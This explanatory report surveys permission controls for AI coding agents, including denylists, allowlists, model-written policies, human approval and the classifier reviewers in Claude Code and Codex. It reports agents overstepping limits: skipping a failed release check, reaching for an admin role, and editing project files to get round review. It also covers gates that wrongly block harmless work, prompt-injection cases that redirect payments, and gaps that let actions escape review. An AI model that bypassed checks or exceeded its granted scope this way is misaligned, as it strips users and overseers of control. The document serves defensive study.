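The sanctions cases ranged from a careless software setting to a bank that deleted names on purpose. For agents, Anthropic identifies four causes of dangerous actions. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve, such as using a password it found. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. In prompt injection, an attacker's hidden instructions redirect the agent. A misaligned model may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this last cause in practice, but models have changed since then.

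A denylist should work best against honest mistakes, because an agent with nothing to hide has little reason to choose an obscure command. Suppose agents use the most familiar deletion command in 95 of every 100 accidental deletions. A list with only that command would stop 95 of them, although Chen and Lin's study would count it as incomplete. Their finding that gaps are more common among rarer commands also suggests, for most operations, that denylists work better against honest mistakes, but they did not measure which commands agents choose.

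A list of actions helps less when the agent's mistake is in choosing the target. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have been someone else's. A sanctions filter makes the same kind of error when it stops Mr Melnikov instead of Mr Belnikov. Deleting a job was a reasonable response to the request, so a rule against the command would also have stopped the agent from deleting the right one.

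An overeager agent is harder to stop because it may respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it. In another of Anthropic's examples, a check failed before a software release, and the agent retried, skipping the check. A denylist might block such an agent's first attempt but miss a second one that takes a different route.

Prompt injection is closest to deliberate sanctions evasion, since a person chooses the instructions to get them through. Chen and Lin assume that this attacker knows the whole denylist, which is realistic because many projects publish the list with their code, and sanctions lists are public too. But the attacker has to act through an agent that may ignore the instructions, so evasion is harder than it was for BNP Paribas, whose own staff could rewrite the messages.

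A misaligned model could exploit gaps in a denylist without an attacker, and its training might well have covered more commands than the person who wrote the list knows. Chen and Lin's entire search for gaps took three hours and $25 of model use. People who write denylists could use the same method to improve them, but a capable agent already has much of the knowledge the search relied on.

Anthropic does not say how often each cause occurs. Even a short denylist could prevent many dangerous actions if most of them are accidents, but its gaps matter much more if attackers cause most of the damage.

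### Why keep a short denylist?

The UT Austin slides call deny patterns for commands "guardrails against accidents, not security". That is still a good reason to have them.

A deny rule can also keep working after other protections have lapsed. In Claude Code, as in Copilot CLI, an allow rule cannot override a deny rule, according to Anthropic. Travis Media's *Claude Code Permission Modes* adds that deny rules apply even in the mode that switches off permission prompts. The denylist therefore still protects someone who has approved too many commands without reading the prompts carefully.

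In a forum post, *Huge fan of "allowlist" terminal (NOT sandbox!)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked for a denylist alongside the allowlist. The user liked approving risky commands individually but wanted to block a few that the agent should never run, including every form of `git push`. Without a denylist, the user had to reject these commands by hand, because the agent often ignored written instructions. The user also wanted the model to be told clearly when a command was refused, so that it could try a different approach or ask for help.

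There are good reasons to keep such a list short. In Claude Code, a broad deny rule blocks every command that matches it, and the user cannot exempt the harmless ones. A list with hundreds of entries would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, and few people would remember why each entry was there. A few rules against irreversible actions that the agent never needs should cause hardly any false positives. For example, if an agent has no reason to delete a company's live database, blocking the usual deletion command won't interrupt its work.

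The main danger is false confidence. Someone who has blocked the best-known deletion command may assume the agent can no longer delete anything, and turn off the prompts. Chen and Lin conclude that a fixed list of command texts is inadequate as the main protection, and suggest combining it with other methods, such as a sandbox. That seems right. The operator should put any files whose loss would be a disaster out of the agent's reach, and keep the deny rule as an extra precaution.

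## What do allowlists of agent actions prevent, and why do users loosen them?

An allowlist of agent actions gives more or less protection depending on what it lists. An operator can list tools, commands, payment recipients or folders, and each kind of list leaves different harms possible.

### One electricity bill, four levels of permission

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in a file called `august.pdf` and enter the amount in a spreadsheet. The agent can read and edit files, use a terminal and make bank transfers. The table shows what an operator might permit at four levels.

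| Level | Permitted for this task | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent has | File editor, terminal, bank transfers | The agent pays the wrong account |
| Which commands run without a prompt | `pdftotext`, which extracts the text of a PDF | The agent extracts the text of a medical report |
| Which values a tool accepts | One transfer to the power company, for the amount on the bill | The bill is a forgery |
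| Which files and addresses the sandbox exposes | The bills folder, the spreadsheet and the bank's address | The agent enters the wrong figure in the spreadsheet |

If the agent has no email tool, instructions hidden in a PDF cannot make it use one. But a terminal can do so many things that the operator also has to control which commands the agent runs there. `pdftotext` is a good command to put on the allowlist because it only converts PDFs to text.

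If the medical reports are outside the sandbox, neither `pdftotext` nor any other program can open them. Anthropic also describes a Claude Code setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project, even in the mode that skips most other prompts. However, a sandbox cannot block wrong transfers while allowing correct ones, because both go to the bank's address. To block the wrong ones, the operator needs to limit the values allowed in a transfer.

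Allowlist entries also have to describe actions by what they do. Many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) say it makes no sense to write rules at that level. One click may open a message and the next may send money. They point to a system that instead checks the requests the browser sends to the website, which show what each click does.

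### Why is permission to send money too broad?

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a similar payment to show what a list of allowed tools misses. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The agent then reads a planted instruction to send the $100 to a different account. The tool and the amount match the user's request, so a list that permits "send money" lets the transfer through.

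ToolFence sets the rules for who may receive money before the agent reads any outside material. A separate language model is given only the user's request and vetted descriptions of the tools, and it writes permissions that specify where each sensitive value must come from. For example, the amount might have to match the user's request, while the recipient might have to match a particular field in the bill. The agent may choose harmless values, such as the wording of a payment note. Each permission to act has a limited number of uses.

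Ordinary code then checks every tool call. A transfer goes ahead only if the tool is permitted, its sensitive values match their sources, the task has reached the right stage and the permission has a use left. The agent may still read the planted instruction and try to obey it, but the instruction cannot add a recipient. A second transfer to the power company would also fail, because the first used up the permission.

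Sometimes the agent needs to take a step that the original permissions left out, such as searching another folder for the bill. ToolFence sends the agent's request for that step to a separate model, which can add a narrow permission for the rest of the task.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, travel and banking tasks with planted prompt injections. With Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal from 21.2 percent to zero. In runs without an attack, the agent completed 64.3 percent of its tasks with ToolFence and 66.3 percent without it.

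Another test, using the model Llama 3.3 70B, measured the effect of removing parts of the system. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1 percent with the full system to 24.0 percent without the checks on values. Removing the option to add permissions during a task hardly changed attack success, but the agent completed only 35.8 percent of its tasks under attack, down from 44.3 percent with the full system and below the 40.1 percent it completed with no protection.

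ToolFence depends on the user's request being sound. In one banking task, the request itself identified the attacker's account as belonging to the user's "new landlord", and ToolFence accepted it. It was also much weaker against attacks spread over many records, which succeeded 29.4 percent of the time with Qwen3-max.

A plain list of tools can still look good on some tests. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the permitted tool calls were enough to achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a list of tools chosen for each task ruled out 83 to 87 percent of attacks, depending on the model that wrote the list. Most AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task does not.

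Toolathlon, their other test, has longer tasks and more than 600 tools. It came without attacks, so the researchers wrote 212, aimed at the tools and data that each task already used. The list of tools ruled out only 32 percent of these attacks. Sapien, their own system, also limits the order of the calls and the values in them, and it ruled out 65 percent. A list of tools can therefore stop an agent summarising email from moving money, but it gives much less protection when the agent's job is to pay bills.

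### Who writes a policy for every task?

A phone app's developer can choose its permissions once because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project. On that site, the agent only needs to open the issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything there.

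Few people would write a new policy by hand before every request, so several systems have a language model do it. In Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, the model reads the request and lists the tool calls that the task needs, with limits on their values. Progent refuses everything else by default. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that the current policy $P$ permits, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

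$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

The model needs approval to add permissions but not to remove them. Suppose the policy lets the agent message anyone on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent learns that its user's name there is "alice". The model can then restrict the permission to messaging "alice" without approval. If a planted instruction leads the model to propose emailing a stranger, the proposal goes to an approver, which can be a person or an automatic setting.

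In its main tests, Progent approved every addition automatically to imitate a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with GPT-4o. When a person reviewed the first policy and every addition, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the changes were additions, so the reviewer had few to read.

Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) reran Progent's published software on AgentDojo and found a larger loss of usefulness. They compared Progent with their own system, AgentCap, which also checks where sensitive values come from but uses policies written by people.

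| System | Tested by | Who writes the policy | Tasks completed without and with it | Attack success without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | Li and colleagues | A model, for each task | 66.3% and 64.3% | 21.2% and 0% |
| AgentCap | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | People, for each kind of work | 81.4% and 78.4% | 45.6% and 5.1% |
| Progent | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | A model, for each task | 81.4% and 68.0% | 45.6% and about 5% |

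The ToolFence row comes from a different agent model, so only the two lower rows are directly comparable. In the rerun, Progent's policies often accepted only the values that the model had anticipated from the request and refused legitimate calls with other values. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had an interest in the result. They also wrote AgentCap's policies after reading descriptions of the test's tasks, whereas an operator has to write policies without seeing future requests.

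A policy refined on one set of tasks can fail badly on another. In *ActGov* (2026), an agent completed 76.7 percent of its tasks with no policy and 60.0 percent with a policy that a model had refined on similar tasks. With a policy refined on a different set of tasks, it completed 10.0 percent. A low attack success rate is then little evidence that the policy can tell harmful actions from useful ones, because an agent that can hardly do anything is also hard to misuse.

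Many of the mistakes are mundane. One Sapien policy allowed only the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the policy blocked a legitimate booking. A similarly small difference in a name can let a sanctioned company through a denylist. Other policies were too loose and permitted changes to a whole software project when the task concerned one file.

On AgentDojo, agents using Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. Writing the policies and checking calls against them also took time. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without any policy.

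More detailed rules can also make an agent more useful. One AgentDojo task asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The model that wrote the simple tool list left out the email tool because an attacker might use it to steal data, so the task failed when the to-do list called for a reply. Banks that de-risk make the same kind of all-or-nothing choice as that model made. Sapien could instead allow email only to the sender.

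Even a modest rate of wrong refusals becomes annoying over a long task. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a gate with fixed rules and put its false-denial rate at 20.4 percent. A case-by-case review corrected that figure to 11.1 percent. If a gate wrongly refused 11.1 percent of harmless actions and the errors were independent, an agent would get through 20 harmless actions without a wrong refusal only about one time in ten.

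### How do permissions widen in use?

An agent's user can often widen the allowlist with one click, whereas an exporter who is tired of waiting for a licence cannot change the embargo. Too many refusals are therefore likely to make the agent's user loosen the allowlist and lose some of its protection, rather than block lawful activity as they do under an embargo. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that people tend to avoid or disable security controls that are too burdensome.

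In the forum thread *How does command allowlist/denylist really work?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes wanting to block a few commands and let the agent run the rest. But the agent kept getting stuck at approval prompts, so the user began adding permitted commands, and the list "grew a lot". The agent still asked for permission to run `grep`, a search command already on the list, when it used certain options. A user in that position has good reason to try a broader entry.

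The software can also make a quick decision last a long time. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the permission is permanent for that command in that project, whereas permission for file edits ends with the session. GitHub gives Copilot users a command that clears a project's saved tool approvals, but they have to remember to run it. A policy written for a single task ends with the task, so users don't have to clear it.

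Setting better rules in advance is difficult too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents. They found that users often had to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they could not inspect, and that a permission set in advance might not suit a later situation.

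Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs code, and Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent in practice to allowing every shell command.

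It is unclear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or of the people who wrote a rule, but very broad rules are common in either case. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the people who wrote a rule, about half of those people wrote a very broad one, or roughly 24 percent of all active users.

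Anthropic also reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Some of those sessions may run in a sandbox with nothing valuable inside, where skipping the prompts is reasonable, but Anthropic does not say how many. It also reports that 62 percent of users have either used the bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is harder to interpret because it counts users who switched off nearly all the prompts together with users who only saved a single harmless command.

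Anthropic published these numbers in an announcement promoting automated review as a replacement for prompts, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly prompts work. Still, the numbers are based on what people did with their settings, which is better evidence than what people say in a survey.

### Why does one rule for Python permit almost everything?

A command such as `pdftotext` does one job, which an operator can tell from its name, but Python runs whatever code it is given. A rule that permits every command beginning with `python` therefore checks the interpreter's name but not the program it will run. An agent can write a new program for each task, and that program can read, change or delete files or contact a website, within the limits of the user's account and any sandbox.

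In the electricity example, the agent might write a short Python program to add the bill to the spreadsheet. The user reads it, finds it harmless and permits Python from then on. The next program might do something completely different, but the rule permits it too because it treats both as the same command.

People write such broad rules because a coding agent may run Python dozens of times in an afternoon with slightly different code, and a list of exact commands would stop it each time. Anthropic says that many users set them up for convenience. Auto mode suspends these rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

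Limiting the values an agent can pass to a tool doesn't work well for tools that run code. Tiffany and colleagues note that a call to a payment tool shows the recipient and amount, so a simple rule can check them. A call to a tool that runs Python contains a whole program, and a rule would have to work out what that program does. For their Toolathlon tests, they removed the Python tool from every agent, which affected a handful of tasks. Someone whose agent needs Python has to rely mainly on the sandbox.

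*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) includes a set of Claude Code permissions meant to let the agent work without permission prompts but keep it off the web. The settings allow every shell command, then deny the agent's web tools and a few common download commands. That denylist omits other programs that can reach the web, such as Python, but the settings also turn on the sandbox, which can close that gap.

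Even a short allowlist can fail if a listed program can do more than the person who listed it realised. An allowlist that includes a general-purpose interpreter is certain to fail this way, because the interpreter can run arbitrary code.

### Do agents choose the least powerful tool?

When a list permits both a narrow tool and a broad one, the agent decides which to use. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. That role would have provided the billing access, but also much more access than requested, and the automated reviewer stopped the attempt.

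In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents use a broader tool when a narrower one would do. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones, any of which could complete the user's task. For a question about a calendar, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also open emails and files. The narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the agent had up to five turns. They counted a failure whenever an agent used a broader tool before trying all the narrow ones.

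Failure rates across eleven models ranged from under 10 percent to 64.9 percent, and six models exceeded 30 percent. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one narrow tool returned an error and in 35 after two did. This standard is strict, since a person whose first two tools had failed might also choose a stronger one. The scenarios were simulated, and newer models may behave differently. But connection errors are common in real work, so an agent that responds to them by using more powerful tools will do so often if its allowlist allows it.

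General safety training did not reliably stop models from choosing overly powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. It taught them to refuse harmful requests, but the rate at which they chose overly powerful tools fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent in one model and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent in the other. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools helped somewhat, though less once those tools began to fail.

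Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 percent after this training, with little change in its scores on general tests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) also trained an agent to use only the access its task required, and that agent completed 99.27 percent of its tasks in the main evaluation. It was the best of three trained versions. On an earlier set of tasks, it finished 97.6 percent safely and the other two finished about 86 percent safely, so repeating the training may give a weaker result.

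If the calendar reader is enough, the operator can remove the broader tool that also opens email. The fact that an agent still picks the broader tool a quarter of the time is not a good reason to keep it on the list. It is hard to know which permissions are enough, but one way to find out is to remove some and see which tasks fail.

*Aletheia* (2026) applies this method to the rule files that coding agents read at the start of a project, which an attacker can use to request excessive permissions. It removes one requested permission at a time, reruns the task in a sandbox and checks whether the permission was necessary. In tests, it detected all 314 malicious rules and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking each rule took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. A similar check might help users trim allowlists that have grown over months, but they would have to rerun a representative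 sample of their usual work, since one task may need a permission that another doesn't use.

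## Who should decide about actions that are on neither list?

An agent will soon propose an action that neither list covers, however carefully the user wrote them. A person or a second AI model can then decide whether to allow it. People tend to decide badly when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless. Models do better with plainly dangerous commands, but in independent tests they approved most actions that overstepped limits the user had never stated.

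### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, up from the 93 percent it reported in March. Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so these high approval rates don't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Users are clearly willing to say no, but a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so these rejections don't show that users would notice a dangerous command.

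A better test is to plant a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped it. The second AI model in Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic calls the classifier, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. In 800 cases only the classifier stopped the command, in 6 only the tester did, and in 110 neither did.

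The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement so far of approval fatigue among people using coding agents, although testers who approve without reading may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

There are other reasons for caution. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer working on a live database might check commands more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Still, the gap is so wide that these objections probably explain only part of it.

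People did much better in a study of everyday tasks, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6 percent of the time.

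Conditions were easier there. More than a third of the requests were unwanted, so refusing was often right. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, and the session took about 11 minutes. Some of the unwanted actions were also so mild that refusing them hardly mattered. One was phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants in this group let the agent do.

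For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred only some of them to the participants. It referred all seven unwanted actions, but the participants approved 46 percent of them.

A third group wrote its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and marked each rule "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When those rules later led to prompts about unwanted actions, they approved two-thirds of them. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Putting an action on the ask-list only postpones the decision, and these participants made it less carefully than the people who had written no rules.

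Software practitioners describe their own habits more favorably. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7 percent of 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. One third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents do seem to adjust their attention to risk to some extent, since 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

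Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a request will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 (with some overlap), the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. Because all the reports describe damage, they can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

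### Can more requests make an agent less safe?

An operator who is worried about missed dangers might have the agent ask about more actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of a tiring reviewer that this can backfire. Let $r$ be the share of dangerous actions that the software refers to a person, and $c(n)$ the share of those that the person stops when she receives $n$ requests in all. Then

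$$\text{share of dangerous actions stopped} = r \times c(n).$$

Referring more actions raises $r$, but it also raises $n$, and $c(n)$ falls as she tires.

A reviewer who receives more requests may stop fewer dangerous actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10 dangerous actions among many harmless ones. One set of rules refers 20 requests to her, including 8 of the dangerous ones. If she stops 17 percent of the dangerous actions she reviews, the rate Anthropic measured early in a session, she stops 1.4 on average. A more cautious set of rules refers several hundred requests, including all 10 dangerous ones. If her rate has fallen to 5 percent by the time those arrive, she stops 0.5 on average.

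*Oversight Has a Capacity* relies on simulation, so it doesn't establish the best number of requests for real people. But the FCA saw the same pattern in banks, where teams overloaded by oversensitive screening were more likely to make mistakes.

### How does auto mode decide?

Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode by default. In one example, which Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project.

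The agent first reads files and searches the project. Those tools are on a fixed allowlist because they can't change anything, so they run immediately, as do commands that the user's own narrow rules permit. The agent then edits a file inside the project, also without review, because the user can inspect and undo the edit with version control. Next, it proposes a shell command that would delete a batch of branches from the shared server, which goes to the classifier.

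The classifier starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the filter flags one, the same model reviews the same material again, with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. Here it should block the command, since the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer and the deletion would be hard to undo.

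The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way, perhaps by deleting only local branches. Repeated refusals still send the decision back to the user. If no user is present, repeated refusals no longer end the run. The agent keeps working without taking the refused action, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. The drawback is that if the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

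A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

Anthropic tested both steps in March 2026.

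| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions in staff sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent doing too much | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful check removes about 95 percent of the false positives, which makes auto mode bearable to use. It also allows some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught, and these account for more than half of the 17 percent.

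The 17 percent is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the ones a classifier would also find hardest to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user, for example, said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server.

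Banks also use a fast filter followed by a careful look, and so does the cascade that Allen and Hatfield built. All of these systems carefully review only flagged cases, so nobody reviews what the filter misses. Apple's staff had no chance to recognise "SIS DOO" because the software never raised an alert. In auto mode, this applies to the 6.6 percent that the fast filter let through and to every action that skips the classifier.

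Unlike auto mode's careful check, a bank's reviewer brings in new information, such as a date of birth or a company's registration papers. Auto mode's check isn't affected by fatigue, but it only re-examines the information that the fast filter already processed.

### Which actions does it always refuse?

One of the two kinds of refusal in Anthropic's configuration guide is a "soft" rule, which blocks an action unless the organisation has listed an exception or the user has asked for exactly that action. Soft rules cover force-pushing and releasing software to live systems. A user can authorise a force-push by asking the agent to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

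A "hard" rule blocks the action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, which means sending code, passwords or other private material to an outsider. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own hard rules.

Sanctions law makes a similar distinction. A bank's customer can't clear a payment to someone on the SDN List by confirming that he intends it, but a general licence can lift the ban for a whole class of payments. OFAC writes both the list and the licences, whereas a Claude Code administrator can accidentally remove a built-in hard rule. If she writes her own list of hard rules and omits the entry that keeps the defaults, her list replaces the built-in one and removes the exfiltration rule.

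Hard rules also depend on a model recognising the action. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule, which applies before the classifier runs. Deny rules have the gaps that Chen and Lin found, so a cautious operator would want both a hard rule and a deny rule.

### How does OpenAI's version differ?

OpenAI's Codex agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a reviewer sees only its requests to cross the boundary, for example to reach the internet or edit a file elsewhere. In Auto-review mode, the reviewer is a separate AI agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer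 way. The other three led to a question for the user, who would have had to decide all 720 requests without Auto-review.

The reviewer approves about 99 percent of what it reviews, more than the 97 percent that Anthropic treats as a sign of reflexive clicking. But an approval rate alone is very weak evidence about any reviewer, human or not.

Trębacz and colleagues report that, on invented test cases, Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of the prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When destructive deletions and tampering are included, the share of prompt injections caught drops to 90.2 percent. OpenAI says that most of those misses were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with Auto-review.

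Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Codex's reviewer can read the output of the agent's tools and run its own read-only checks, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action the reviewer refused, but the reviewer can still refuse it again.

OpenAI reports that its own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused, and that the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox. Cursor, whose coding tool has a similar mode, reports that its classifier blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats include at least one interruption. Those figures show how rarely the classifier interrupts users, but they don't measure how often it fails to block an action it should.

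### What did the later tests for Anthropic find?

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a project is public, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The share of attacks missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught.

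Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

That result reflects the models more than the permission checks. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time with no checks at all, so auto mode could prevent almost nothing. Auto-review made a larger measurable difference, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time without it. Ten runs of one scenario are also not independent attacks. If each of the 72 scenarios counts once, seeing no successful attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of about 4 percent. Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted a disaster in coding agent security for 2026,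 wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

For its third comparison, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. However, some users choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who says he leaves auto mode whenever a session touches live infrastructure. Manual sessions could therefore contain more harm even if manual review worked better than auto mode.

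### Why did an independent test find an 81 percent miss rate?

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in April, reports the first independent test of auto mode. The benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in which the user's goal is clear but its limits are not. The tasks involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, and clearing out old files and branches. For each task, the researchers set in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode allowed 81.0 percent of the actions that went beyond those items.

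Part of the gap between 81 and 17 percent comes from actions that the classifier never checked. Of the agents' 253 changes, 36.8 percent were edits to files inside the project, which skip review. When the usual command for clearing out old files was unavailable, agents often edited the project's records directly to get the same effect. On those tasks, 92.9 percent of the overreaching actions went through. Anthropic had exempted these edits on the assumption that they were low-risk, but agents used them to do things that would otherwise have needed approval. Chen and Lin found the same weakness in denylists, though here it lies in the rule for which actions get reviewed.

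Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 percent of the bad ones. It therefore blocked about 30 percent of the bad actions, compared with 31.9 percent of the permitted ones. On these tasks it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the choice of cases. Somebody had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 actions as going too far. In AmPermBench, an action can be wrong because it breaks a limit that appears only in the benchmark's answer key. Ji and colleagues therefore say that their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's.

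In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in November. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's permission checker approved 54 percent of the overreaching actions, Codex's approved 93 percent and Qwen Code's approved 80 percent. Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't include that limit.

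The researchers then stated the limits of each request in one added sentence, for example that the agent may delete only files belonging to "alex" in one part of the system. They showed the checkers the same actions again.

| Checker | Overreach missed, original request | Overreach missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
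| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together, which changing a threshold can't achieve. The added sentence works like a plain-language allowlist for a single task.

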